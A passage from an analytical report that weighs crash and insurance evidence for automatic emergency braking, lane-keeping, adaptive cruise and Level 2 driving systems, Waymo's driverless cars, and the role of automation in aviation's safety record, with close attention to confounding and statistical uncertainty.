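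The injury figures cannot show whether AEB prevented a crash or made it less severe. If AEB brakes too late to prevent a serious crash but makes it a minor one, that counts as one fewer serious crash, just as if the cars had never touched.

AEB also seems to have improved. Its effectiveness, meaning the share of crashes it prevented, was 45.5 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. This comparison is less certain than the overall result because by 2020 few new cars lacked AEB. PARTS therefore measured the yearly trend in crash rates among unequipped cars up to 2019 and assumed that it continued. If new cars were getting safer faster than that for other reasons, the later figure overstates AEB's effect.

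Halving rear-end striking crashes reduces total crashes by far less than half. In the PARTS data, only about 8 percent of the 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles had struck the back of another vehicle in a two-vehicle crash.

Some drivers may follow more closely or look at their phones more because they trust the car to brake. The 49 percent figure already includes any rear-end crashes that result, and the benefit is still large. It excludes any extra crashes of other kinds, so it does not rule out complacency altogether.

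### Where AEB does less

The main PARTS study found that the benefit of AEB shrinks with the driver's age, from 52.3 percent for drivers under 25 to 35.3 percent for those aged 75 and over. AEB was also less effective in the dark, on wet roads, on curves and in full-size pickup trucks. Effectiveness rose by about 4 percent for each 1,000-pound decrease in vehicle weight, though the study could not separate the effect of weight from that of other features of heavy vehicles. Models that failed the US government's braking tests also did worse on the road, which suggests that the tests are a useful measure of real-world performance.

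PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) used a different method to look for conditions in which AEB is less effective. If AEB prevents fewer crashes on snow than on dry roads, a larger share of the cars that still crash on snow should have it. Among striking cars, 20.6 percent had AEB on dry roads and 27.7 percent had it on snow or slush. Among struck cars, the share fell from 38.2 percent on dry roads to 33.8 percent on snow, so the increase among striking cars isn't explained by AEB being more common in cars driven on snow. Cars with AEB were also overrepresented among striking cars on ice, on curves and with older drivers.

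Applying the same formula to the published shares still gives a reduction of about 25 percent on snow or slush, compared with 58 percent on dry roads, so the data do not suggest that AEB makes driving on snow more dangerous. But both figures are unadjusted, and the overall figure fell from 58 to 49 percent after adjustment, so the real benefit on snow could be quite small. PARTS describes its findings as associations and did not control for how people drove or for improvements in AEB over the years.

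Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists has a much weaker record. The PARTS injury study found that cars with the system had 8.5 percent fewer crashes in which they hit and injured a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone on a device such as a scooter (confidence interval 3.6 to 13.2 percent). In the August report, 29 percent of the cars that hit people aged 15 to 19 had the system, compared with 25 percent for all ages. PARTS speculates that teenagers may appear in front of the car with less warning. The age comparison has no control group, because crashes in which another vehicle strikes the car involve no pedestrian whose age could be compared.

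### Who paid, and what each study can separate

The US transport department and NHTSA funded the phase of PARTS that began in 2025, according to MITRE (2025). The carmakers contribute data and staff time and help direct the research. In return they get anonymity, since PARTS requires at least three carmakers in every class of vehicle. The results therefore cannot show whose AEB works best, and some systems may be much better or much worse than the 49 percent average.

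The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, or UMTRI (2026), avoided this averaging by studying a single carmaker. It matched about 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states, using the same method and control crash as PARTS. The table compares the two studies' results for crashes with injuries. The braking and road-departure results include moderate or worse injuries, and the pedestrian and cyclist results also include possible injuries.

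| Crash | System | UMTRI, GM cars | PARTS, nine carmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking from behind | AEB | 57% fewer | 55.3% fewer |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | Pedestrian AEB | 35% fewer | 8.5% fewer |
| Single car leaving the road | Lane departure prevention | 14% fewer | 9.2% fewer |

The close agreement on AEB is less reassuring than it looks because the studies are not independent of each other. GM is a member of PARTS, and UMTRI advises it. UMTRI describes its estimates for GM as independent, but *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (CollisionWeek, 2026) describes the series as work that UMTRI has produced for GM. GM sponsored an earlier report in the series, *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), and three of its five authors worked for the company. One of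 them, Susan Owen, also co-chaired the PARTS group on methods. These ties are not evidence that anyone biased the results, but any flaw in the shared method would affect both sets of figures.

GM's pedestrian results may have been better than those in PARTS because its cars were newer. PARTS also had its best pedestrian results in the newest cars, although that difference could have been due to chance. GM's system may also be better than most. The published figures aren't enough to tell which factor matters more.

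Both studies estimate each system's effect from the type of crash it is meant to prevent. AEB isn't designed to keep a car on the road, so it has little effect on the estimates for lane departure systems, even though the same cars often have both. This method fails when several features address the same type of crash. UMTRI found 86 percent fewer backing crashes in cars with automatic reverse braking, a rear camera, parking sensors and an alert for crossing traffic, but it cannot determine how much each feature contributed.

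Insurance records provide a more independent check. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which insurers fund along with its sister organisation IIHS, studied claims for Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Insurers pay for crashes and don't sell cars, so they have less reason than a carmaker to flatter the equipment. The cars came with one of six bundles, which HLDI (2025) lists from A to F. Each contained everything in the one before:

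- A: AEB with a collision warning
- B: ACC, lane departure warning and automatic high beams added
- C: lane departure prevention added
- D: pedestrian AEB added
- E: an alert for tired or distracted drivers added
- F: automatic braking in reverse added

IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that claims for damage to other people's property were 13 percent less frequent with bundle A and 39 percent less frequent with bundle F. Claims for injuries to other people were 9 and 21 percent less frequent, respectively, though the 21 percent reduction was not statistically significant.

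The 13 percent for AEB is consistent with the 49 percent from PARTS, because HLDI counted claims from every type of crash, while PARTS counted only the type that AEB should prevent. Insurance claims also include minor bumps in car parks that are seldom reported to the police, which is why braking in reverse brought one of the two largest improvements in the Mazda study. The other came with pedestrian AEB.

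Comparing successive bundles can't isolate the effect of each feature, because Mazda kept improving the older features while it added new ones. A car with bundle D, for example, had better AEB as well as pedestrian detection. Bundle B added ACC along with two other features. The alert for tired or distracted drivers added no benefit, possibly because it starts working only after about 20 minutes at speeds between 41 and 86 mph.

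### Why lane systems do so much less

For lane systems, PARTS counted crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. Lane departure warning, which alerts the driver without steering, had no statistically significant effect on its own. The raw figures in the table come from applying the formula to the main study's counts, and the adjusted figures come from the injury study.

| Equipment | Raw reduction, all crashes | Adjusted reduction, all crashes | Adjusted reduction, moderate or worse injury |
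|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 8% | 2% (not significant) | 5% (not significant) |
| Warning and lane departure prevention | 32% | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Warning, lane departure prevention and lane centering | 40% | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Adjustment took 9 points off the raw figure for AEB but removed most of the apparent benefit of lane departure prevention. What is left depends heavily on whether the adjustment was right. Suppose equipped cars would have had 5 percent fewer of the relevant crashes anyway, for some reason that the model missed. The estimate for AEB would then fall from 49 to about 46 percent, while the 5.3 percent for lane departure prevention would fall to almost nothing. The published confidence interval, from 3.1 to 7.4 percent, does not cover this kind of error. (An error in the other direction would mean that the system is about twice as good as it looks.)

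Such an error is plausible because crashes in which a car is hit from behind are a poor measure of how much cars are driven in the conditions where they run off the road. In the August data, 63 percent of the single-vehicle departures were on two-lane roads, compared with 31 percent of the crashes in which the car was hit from behind. About a quarter of the departures were on unlit roads in the dark, compared with 3 percent of the other group. If equipped cars do more of their driving in city traffic, they will get hit from behind more and run off country roads less, and the difference will look like an effect of the lane system.

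PARTS also attributes the low figures to drivers switching the systems off. Its data show only which systems each car was built with, and it cites IIHS research showing that drivers use lane keeping systems less than the other features. If half the drivers had lane departure prevention off, a measured effect of 5.3 percent would mean an effect of nearly 11 percent when it was on. But this cannot plausibly explain the whole gap with AEB, because about eight in nine drivers would need to have lane departure prevention off for it to be as effective as AEB when on.

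Lane departure crashes are also harder to prevent. Lane departure prevention is meant for a car that drifts across a visible line, but the crash category includes any single vehicle that ran off the road, crossed the centre line, hit a fixed object or rolled over while going straight, following a curve or leaving its lane. Some of these vehicles were skidding or swerving to avoid something. In the August data, 37 percent of the departures happened on wet, icy, snowy or loose surfaces, compared with 15 percent of the struck crashes. A gentle steering correction would do little for the drivers who lost grip on these surfaces, though not all of them did. Police reports don't record whether the road had usable lane markings, and the systems usually don't work at low speeds.

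A steering correction is also a weaker intervention than braking. When AEB stops a car short of the one in front, the emergency is over even if the driver never looked up. After lane departure prevention steers a car back into its lane, the car is still travelling at full speed, and a driver who is asleep or drunk may drift out again a few seconds later. The driver can also override the correction by holding the wheel. The system therefore depends on the driver to recover. Partial automation similarly depends on the driver to take over.

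The figures may understate the benefit. A car that drifts out of its lane can also sideswipe another car or hit an oncoming one head-on, but PARTS left out these crashes because its data do not show which vehicle left its lane first.

Lane centering made no measurable difference, since the results with and without it are well within each other's margins of error. This is only weak evidence about lane centering, because PARTS cannot tell whether it was on, and drivers use it mostly on motorways, while most of the departures were on two-lane roads. But the results for bigger and faster roads are not encouraging either. In the main study, cars with all three lane systems had the smallest reduction where the speed limit was 65 mph or more. In the August report, they were overrepresented in departures on roads with three lanes or with five or more. PARTS calls the second finding "somewhat counterintuitive",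 because those roads are often major highways, where lane systems should work best.

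## Crash data for adaptive cruise control and lane centering

AEB prevents about half of the rear-end crashes it targets. ACC and lane centering could plausibly prevent more, because they keep a longer following distance and a steadier lane position before an emergency develops. Closer study has not supported the added benefit that early insurance data seemed to show.

### Nissan and BMW insurance claims

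HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) was the first study to separate a Level 2 system from the emergency features sold with it. ProPILOT Assist adds lane centering to Nissan's ACC, and in 2018 it was an option on the most expensive version of the Rogue, a small SUV. HLDI used a statistical model to estimate ProPILOT's effect on claim frequency after accounting for ACC and the other features.

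| Type of claim | Change with ProPILOT | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | −12% | −23% to +1% |
| Damage to the insured car | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Injuries to other people | −43% | −70% to +10% |
| Injuries in the insured car, states with fault-based insurance | −30% | −58% to +16% |
| Injuries in the insured car, no-fault states | −28% | −47% to −2% |

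All five estimates are reductions, but only the last is statistically significant. If ProPILOT had no effect and the five results were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 23 percent. Cars with ProPILOT accounted for only 2 percent of the insured time, or roughly 9,000 car-years.

HLDI concluded that early evidence showed ProPILOT preventing crashes, but had trouble explaining how. On the same cars, ACC was associated with slightly more property damage claims, and HLDI's earlier studies had found no consistent benefit from lane departure systems. One suggestion was that lane centering encourages people to use ACC. In a trial with a Volvo, drivers used the combined system three times as much as ACC alone. HLDI also found 8 percent fewer property damage claims with ACC on three other Nissan models, where its effect was easier to separate from those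 of other features.

HLDI repeated the Rogue analysis in 2021 with another model year and no longer found a benefit. According to a summary by IIHS (2024), property damage claims were 8 percent less frequent with AEB and a collision warning, and neither ACC nor ProPILOT lowered claim frequency further.

ACC looked better in the results for BMWs. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) compared cars with different packages of these features to cars with none of them.

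| Package | Change in property damage claims | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AEB, with collision and lane departure warnings | −12.8% | −15.8% to −9.6% |
| The same, plus ACC | −24.7% | −34.8% to −13.0% |
| The same, plus ACC, lane centering and an alert for crossing traffic | −25.0% | −28.8% to −21.0% |

Cars with ACC and AEB had about twice the benefit of cars with AEB alone, a difference of 12 points, and lane centering appeared to add nothing. Cicchino later found that the BMWs with ACC also had a better version of AEB, which on some models worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph. It is therefore impossible to tell from the claims how much of the 12 points came from ACC and how much from better emergency braking.

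The estimate for lane centering avoids that problem, since the cars with and without it both had the better AEB. But it is imprecise, because fewer than 1 percent of the insured cars had ACC without lane centering. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the effect of lane centering could have been anywhere from about a 14 percent reduction in claims to about a 16 percent increase.

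People who buy expensive options may also make fewer claims for reasons unrelated to those options. BMW's night vision system warns of pedestrians and animals in the dark, so it should do little to stop a driver hitting other cars. Yet BMWs with both night vision and adaptive headlights had 17 percent fewer property damage claims than cars with neither, while those with adaptive headlights alone had 8 percent fewer.

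### Rogues on fast and slow roads

Insurance claims don't show what kind of road a crash happened on, so minor collisions in car parks could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states to study the same Nissans and BMWs. Cicchino counted rear-end crashes in which the Nissan Rogue hit the vehicle in front and crashes in which a car unintentionally left its lane, and estimated mileage from odometer readings.

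The table shows rear-end crashes. The rates are per 100 million miles of all driving, because the odometer readings could not be split by road type.

| Rogue equipment | Motorway crashes | Motorway rate | Crashes on roads of 35 mph or less | Rate on those roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the systems | 525 | 15.9 | 597 | 18.1 |
| AEB | 422 | 11.7 | 432 | 12.0 |
| AEB and ACC | 107 | 10.7 | 121 | 12.1 |
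| AEB and ProPILOT | 73 | 8.9 | 54 | 6.6 |

Cicchino then adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex. On motorways, Rogues with ProPILOT had 26 percent fewer crashes per mile than Rogues with AEB alone (rate ratio 0.74, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). The ratio for ACC without lane centering was 0.90, which could easily be due to chance. A researcher who looked only at motorways would probably have concluded that ProPILOT prevents a quarter of rear-end crashes.

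On roads with limits of 35 mph or less, however, the ratio for ProPILOT was 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80), a reduction of 43 percent. Drivers rarely use the system on these roads, and below 37 mph its lane centering works only behind another vehicle, so most of this difference must come from something else about the cars or their owners. The owners may be more careful drivers, for example, and they would presumably be careful on motorways too.

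If that other factor also reduced motorway crashes by 43 percent, the motorway ratio would have been 0.57 without any effect from ProPILOT. The actual ratio of 0.74 is 1.3 times as high, which would mean that ProPILOT made motorway driving more dangerous, but the data are too sparse to support that conclusion. Combining the uncertainty in the two ratios gives a range of roughly 0.8 to 2.0 for the 1.3 figure, which includes both a modest benefit and a doubling of crashes.

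Lane departure crashes followed a similar pattern, with a ratio of 0.75 on motorways and 0.69 on slow roads, compared with Rogues that had lane departure prevention alone. Better headlights may explain part of the difference. The motorway difference was largest in the dark, where the ratio was 0.57, and IIHS reports that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better of two headlight sets. In other IIHS research, headlights of that standard reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 percent, so they could explain only part of the 43 percent difference in the dark. They are also less likely to explain the difference in rear-end crashes, because the car in front has its own lights.

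The comparison with slow roads removes the main reason to credit ProPILOT, but it doesn't prove that the system is useless, because it assumes that people with and without ProPILOT split their miles between fast and slow roads in the same way. Suppose ProPILOT owners drive 40 percent of their miles on motorways and 30 percent on slow roads, while other owners drive 30 percent on motorways and 40 percent on slow roads. Dividing by the miles driven on each type of road would change the motorway ratio from 0.74 to about 0.56 and the slow-road ratio from 0.57 to 0.76. ProPILOT would then look helpful again, because the reduction would be larger on motorways, where people use it. Such a difference is plausible, since people who drive a lot on motorways have more reason to pay for the system, but nobody has measured it for these cars.

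### What the BMW results can exclude

For BMWs, Cicchino studied only lane departure crashes, because of the difference in AEB. Adding ACC and lane centering to lane departure prevention gave a motorway rate ratio of 0.89 (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.17), and the cars with the full system had only 72 such crashes. This agrees with the PARTS data, in which lane centering made no measurable difference.

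The interval is even less informative about what happens while the system is on. Cicchino cites a trial in which drivers used Volvo's Pilot Assist for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If BMW owners used their system for 20 percent of their motorway miles, and crashes would otherwise be spread evenly over those miles, a system that prevented every lane departure crash while on would give a ratio of 0.80, and one that increased those crashes by 85 percent while on would give 1.17. Both are within the interval. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that current systems prevent crashes, but it does not contradict the argument that drivers are in more danger while they supervise one.

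These were also early systems, and Cicchino notes that they do not represent what Nissan and BMW sell now. Newer versions might keep cars in their lane more reliably, which could prevent more crashes or, if the general argument is right, make drivers less attentive.

### How many crashes the systems could prevent

Partial automation that works only on interstates could prevent only a small share of all crashes. Cicchino reports that in 2021, rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates made up 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States. If every car had partial automation and drivers used it for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most half of these, or 3 percent of all crashes, even if it never failed.

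AEB and lane departure prevention would stop some of those crashes. If they prevented a third, partial automation could prevent at most another 2 percent of all crashes. A more realistic system that prevented a quarter of the remainder would reduce total crashes by half a percent. By comparison, AEB prevents about half of the crashes in a category that includes about 8 percent of the crash-involved vehicles in the PARTS data.

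The upper limit would rise if drivers used partial automation on more kinds of road, as some newer systems allow. It also applies to the national total, so someone who drives all day on interstates could gain much more from a good system than these percentages suggest.

The possible harm has no similar limit. A system can prevent at most the crashes that would have happened without it, but it could more than double the number of crashes, and an inattentive driver can have kinds of crashes that the 6 percent leaves out. Because the possible benefit is small, even a modest increase in risk should be taken seriously.

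### Crashes in cars with Super Cruise

Studies of General Motors' Super Cruise include data on when drivers used the system. Super Cruise combines ACC and lane centering, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads GM has mapped, and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead.

*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs that had Super Cruise with Cadillacs that had the same emergency features but lacked it. GM sponsored the work and employed three of the five authors. Police reports from 12 states yielded 276 usable crashes on roads where Super Cruise could operate, but only 18 involved cars equipped with it. Eleven of those were relevant rear-end, sideswipe or road-departure crashes. For eight of the 11, GM could tell whether Super Cruise had been on.

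Super Cruise had been on in one of the eight crashes, a rear-end crash that happened at about the time the system stopped working normally. The team could not determine what part, if any, the system had played. Drivers had Super Cruise on for about 18 percent of their motorway miles, so if it made no difference, one or two of the eight crashes should have happened with it on.

One in eight is therefore an unremarkable result. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from 0.3 to 53 percent, which is compatible with a crash rate close to zero while Super Cruise is on, or with a rate about five times as high as when it is off. The one-in-eight figure is also not adjusted for differences in risk between miles on these roads, although drivers tend to switch Super Cruise on when traffic is light.

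Leslie and colleagues also compared all the equipped and unequipped cars by quasi-induced exposure, using crashes in which the car was struck as the control. The odds of a rear-end striking crash were about 40 percent lower in cars with Super Cruise, while the odds of a sideswipe were 58 or 85 percent higher, depending on which control crashes they counted. None of these differences was statistically significant. When they instead used sideswipes on roads where Super Cruise did not operate as the control, the apparent increase shrank to 7 percent, because the equipped cars had more sideswipes on those roads too. The increase therefore can't be attributed to Super Cruise, just as Cicchino's check on slow roads showed that an apparent benefit couldn't be attributed to the system.

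Detecting a safety benefit from Super Cruise would take a much larger study. If the system prevented a fifth of the relevant crashes while on and drivers used it for a fifth of their miles, equipped cars would have 4 percent fewer relevant crashes overall. Leslie and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 14,500 relevant crashes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this reduction, if a quarter of the cars were equipped.

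### Hard braking with Super Cruise

In *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues studied hard braking rather than crashes because crashes are so rare. They collected data wirelessly from 2,642 Cadillacs with Super Cruise and 1,196 similar cars with adaptive cruise control but no Super Cruise. Drivers covered 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on. None of the cars sent an automatic crash notification from a road where Super Cruise could operate.

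The same cars also sent no crash notifications over roughly eight million motorway miles with Super Cruise off. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, a later study of 2021 models by the same team (LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues), added 2.8 million miles with Super Cruise on and no notifications. Together, the two studies are still compatible with one crash notification every 1.5 million miles.

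The first study compared hard braking on trips over the same stretch of road at a similar time of day. The threshold for hard braking was a deceleration of 2.6 metres per second squared, or nearly 6 mph per second. Adjusted for traffic flow, the odds of hard braking were 42 percent lower with Super Cruise on than in a mixture of manual and ACC driving. In the later study, the reduction in hard braking was 37 percent when traffic flowed freely 92 percent of the time, the typical level, and 22 percent when it flowed freely only half the time.

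This is the most favourable road evidence for partial automation in these studies, but ACC may account for most of the benefit. In the similar Cadillacs without Super Cruise, LeBlanc and colleagues found that ACC alone reduced the odds of hard braking by 40 percent compared with manual driving. That figure and the Super Cruise figure have different baselines, so comparing them doesn't rule out a benefit from lane centering, but it shows no sign of a large one. Drivers also changed lanes much less often with Super Cruise on, by 54 to 75 percent in the later study. Some of the reduction in hard braking may come from drivers who switched the system on after deciding to stay in one lane.

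The count may also have missed some hard braking. Pressing the brake switches Super Cruise off, so the hardest part of a driver's braking could come just after the period counted as engaged. LeBlanc and colleagues examined the five seconds after each disengagement separately. After takeover requests issued for reasons other than inattention or a motorway exit, the ratio of hard to gentle braking was higher than in matched driving without the system. These may be cases in which the system handed back control at a difficult moment. The researchers could not tell whether the car or the driver was braking.

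Hard braking is also an imperfect proxy for crashes. ACC brakes early and smoothly for a slowing car, which reduces hard braking even when the driver would not have crashed without it. Bainbridge's argument implies a different kind of crash, in which neither the automation nor the inattentive driver detects the hazard. Neither brakes before such a crash, so a count of hard braking would not capture the warning signs. The braking data are stronger evidence that ACC makes ordinary following smoother than they are that drivers and Super Cruise together handle failures well.

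### Tesla's comparison

Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with Autopilot on and for driving with only the car's emergency systems active. The company uses its safety figures to promote its cars, but they compare different roads as well as different systems. Cicchino cites *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2024), in which Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's rates for the amount of motorway driving. The adjustment narrowed the gap between the rates with and without Autopilot.

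An invented example shows how much the mix of roads can matter. Suppose that 90 percent of miles with Autopilot on are on motorways, but only 20 percent of miles with it off, and that motorways have a third of the crash rate of other roads. Autopilot would then appear to cut crashes by more than half even if it had no effect.

Adjusting for road type makes the comparison fairer but doesn't account for differences in motorway driving conditions. LeBlanc and colleagues found that drivers were less likely to switch on Super Cruise in heavy traffic, in rain and on curved stretches. If Tesla drivers make similar choices, their motorway miles with Autopilot on are also easier than those with it off. A convincing comparison would use the same cars on the same roads in similar traffic and weather, and would count crashes in which the driver took over just before impact.

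Insurance records for Teslas have similar problems. HLDI's 2017 study of the Model S found that claims for damage to the insured car were 13 percent less frequent after a software update made Autopilot available. No other type of claim changed significantly. The update also added other features, including one to avoid side collisions, so the reduction may not be due to Autopilot.

### Driverless cars in cities

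The evidence is much more favourable for Waymo's fully automated cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that these cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The comparison includes only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and Waymo supplied the mileage data.

The main difficulty was counting human and Waymo crashes in the same way. Companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They kept 22 percent of the crashes, including 64 that Waymo cars had in about 50 million miles with nobody supervising.

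The estimate is based on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the reduction compared with human drivers is between about 59 and 75 percent. Deciding which crashes to count adds more uncertainty, but those decisions would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. If the researchers had wrongly excluded one Waymo crash for each one they kept, the reduction would still be 36 percent. The reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

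Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. This figure and the 26 percent for ProPILOT have different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show that full automation is far safer than partial automation. The ProPILOT figure comes from a comparison of Rogues that all had AEB, while the Waymo figure comes from a comparison with all human drivers in the area, many of them in cars without AEB.

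Robotaxis and Level 2 systems also operate in different conditions. A robotaxi in a city meets pedestrians, junctions and parked cars, usually at low speeds, while a driver using ACC and lane centering on a motorway meets few of these but has less time to respond to a stopped lorry. Human drivers crash more per mile on city streets, so automation has more crashes to prevent there. Waymo's cars drive the whole trip within a limited area, whereas a driver can switch a Level 2 system off in difficult conditions, and those miles then count as manual driving.

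The Waymo result is good evidence that one fully automated system is safer than human drivers in the cities where it operates. It does not show how safe the same car would be with a person supervising it. A person was supervising the car in 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes, but Waymo did not provide the mileage for supervised driving, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate to compare with that of the driverless cars.

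## How much of aviation's safety record is due to automation

Pilots have supervised autopilots since the first passenger jets, and flying has become far safer over the same decades. This makes aviation the longest-running example of partial automation working well. To know how much of the improvement came from automation, we need to separate its effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

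### The fall in accident rates

Airline accident rates are usually given per million flights, not per mile, because the risk is concentrated around take-off and landing, and even a long flight has only one of each. The two most common rates are for fatal accidents and for hull losses, which are accidents that destroy the aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair.

Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million flights in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to Boeing data quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The decline has continued, and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate was 60 percent lower in 2016 to 2025 than in the previous decade, and the hull loss rate 58 percent lower.

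The main sources give different figures for 2025 because they cover different aircraft and accidents. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers much the same jets as Boeing does. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, and IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also include propeller aircraft.

| Source | Aircraft covered | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Flights (millions) | Rate per million flights |
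|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Larger jets | 3 | 33.1 | 0.09 |
| Airbus | Larger jets | 3 | 35.2 | 0.09 |
| ICAO | Jets and propeller aircraft, scheduled flights | 4 | 38 | 0.11 |
| IATA | Jets and propeller aircraft, including charter and cargo | 8 | 38.7 | 0.21 |

Boeing and Airbus both left out the year's deadliest crash because investigators had not yet classified its cause. In that crash, an Air India 787 lost thrust after take-off and 260 people died.

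One year's change is weak evidence of a trend. ICAO reports that the fatal accident rate fell 60 percent from 2024 to 2025, but the number of accidents fell only from ten to four. If the underlying risk had not changed, a split of the 14 accidents at least that uneven would still occur nearly one time in five. IATA's five-year average, which is more informative, fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

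### Airbus's four generations of jet

Airbus sorts jets into four generations by cockpit technology and compares their ten-year average accident rates. It counts accidents that cause only serious injuries as "fatal."

| Generation | In service from | Main new technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
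| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | "Glass cockpits" with electronic displays, and computers that manage the route | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces | 0.04 | 2025 |

Airbus says the comparison "clearly illustrates" the value of investing in technology, though it also credits regulation, training and safety culture. But Airbus stops reporting a generation once it makes fewer than a million flights a year, so the rates for the first two generations come from earlier and more dangerous periods (see the last column of the table). The step from generation 1 to generation 2 is the most relevant to partial automation because it brought better autopilots, but the two rates were recorded almost three decades apart.

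Over the same years, generation 4 jets had less than a third of the fatal accident rate of generation 3 jets. But generation 4's ten-year rate of 0.04 per million flights represents fewer than ten accidents, since these jets made only about 21 million flights in 2025, their busiest year. Some accidents also had little to do with the technology that separates the generations. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 jets. One collided with a military helicopter, one lost an engine on take-off, and one veered off the runway and hit a ground vehicle. Fly-by-wire is unlikely to have prevented the first two.

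The newer jets also combine autopilots with protective automation, such as systems that warn of terrain or stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft. Airbus credits these systems with much of the safety gain. If they account for it, the gain is weak evidence about the safety of supervising an autopilot. Even the first generation had autopilots, so the comparison also has no hand-flown baseline.

### What else changed

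Several other things improved while the new jets were entering service:

- **Engines and airframes.** Manufacturers made them more reliable.
- **Navigation.** Pilots once tuned radios to ground stations and worked out their position from the bearings. They now see it on a moving map. This is partly automation too, but it gives the pilot information and does not fly the aircraft.
- **Air traffic control.** Controllers gained better surveillance, and new approach procedures gave pilots vertical guidance down to the runway.
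- **Crew training.** Simulators improved, and in the 1980s airlines widely adopted crew resource management, which trains pilots to communicate and to challenge each other's mistakes.
- **Incident reporting.** Airlines began to collect voluntary reports from pilots and share data, so they could fix problems before an accident.
- **Regulation.** Authorities required airlines to manage safety risks systematically, and international audits checked the authorities themselves.

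The accident rate also depends on which airlines are flying. In 2025, IATA's members had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. That gap is larger than the one between generations 3 and 4, although part of it may be due to aircraft type, since propeller aircraft have about four times the accident rate of jets. A shift of flights towards safer regions cannot explain the whole long-term decline, because rates fell within regions too. In Boeing's data, the fatal accident rate for North and Central America fell from 0.30 per million flights in 1996–2005 to 0.09 in 2016–2025.

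The timing of the safety gains also does not closely match the introduction of automation. Accident rates fell fastest in the 1960s, before glass cockpits and fly-by-wire. Both were already in service in the early 1990s, when the US fatal accident rate stopped improving, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Government and industry responded in 1998 with a joint programme to find and fix the main hazards, and by 2007 the death rate had fallen by 83 percent. But airlines replace their fleets slowly, so the benefits of a new design may take decades to appear in the overall rate. Regulators also made terrain warning systems mandatory during this period, so protective automation probably contributed to the later fall.

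### Fairer comparisons

Boeing's accident rates for individual aircraft types allow a closer comparison than rates for whole generations. They cover fatal hull losses over each type's entire time in service.

| Type | Airbus's generation | Fatal hull losses | Rate per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-100 and -200 | 2 | 51 | 0.87 |
| Boeing 737-300 to -500 | 3 | 21 | 0.27 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 3 | 11 | 0.08 |
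| Boeing 737 MAX | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Airbus A320 family, before the "neo" | 4 | 14 | 0.07 |

The 737-600 to -900 and the older A320s do similar work for similar airlines, and their rates are almost equal even though only the Airbus has fly-by-wire. Allowing for chance, the Boeing's true rate could be between about half and two and a half times the Airbus's. The comparison is slightly unfair to the A320, which entered service about a decade earlier, when flying was more dangerous, but it shows no sign of a threefold advantage for the Airbus. Within generation 3, the 737-300 to -500 has more than three times the rate of its successor, the 737-600 to -900. The MAX's high rate comes from only two crashes, but an automatic system that pushed the nose down contributed to both.

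Older jets often pass to poorer airlines, so another approach is to compare jets at the same age. In *Analysis of Impact of Aircraft Age on Safety for Air Transport Jet Airplanes*, Hansman (2019) examined accidents from 1959 to 2012 and found that the fatal accident rate was unrelated to age until jets were 27 years old. The rate for all accidents rose weakly after 20 years, mainly in Africa and not at all in North America or Europe. This suggests that who operates an old jet matters more than its age. The study had support from a group of manufacturers, leasing companies and banks, which benefit if old jets keep their value. Hansman also had to count accidents per year of service instead of per flight, which understates old jets' risk per flight if they fly less often.

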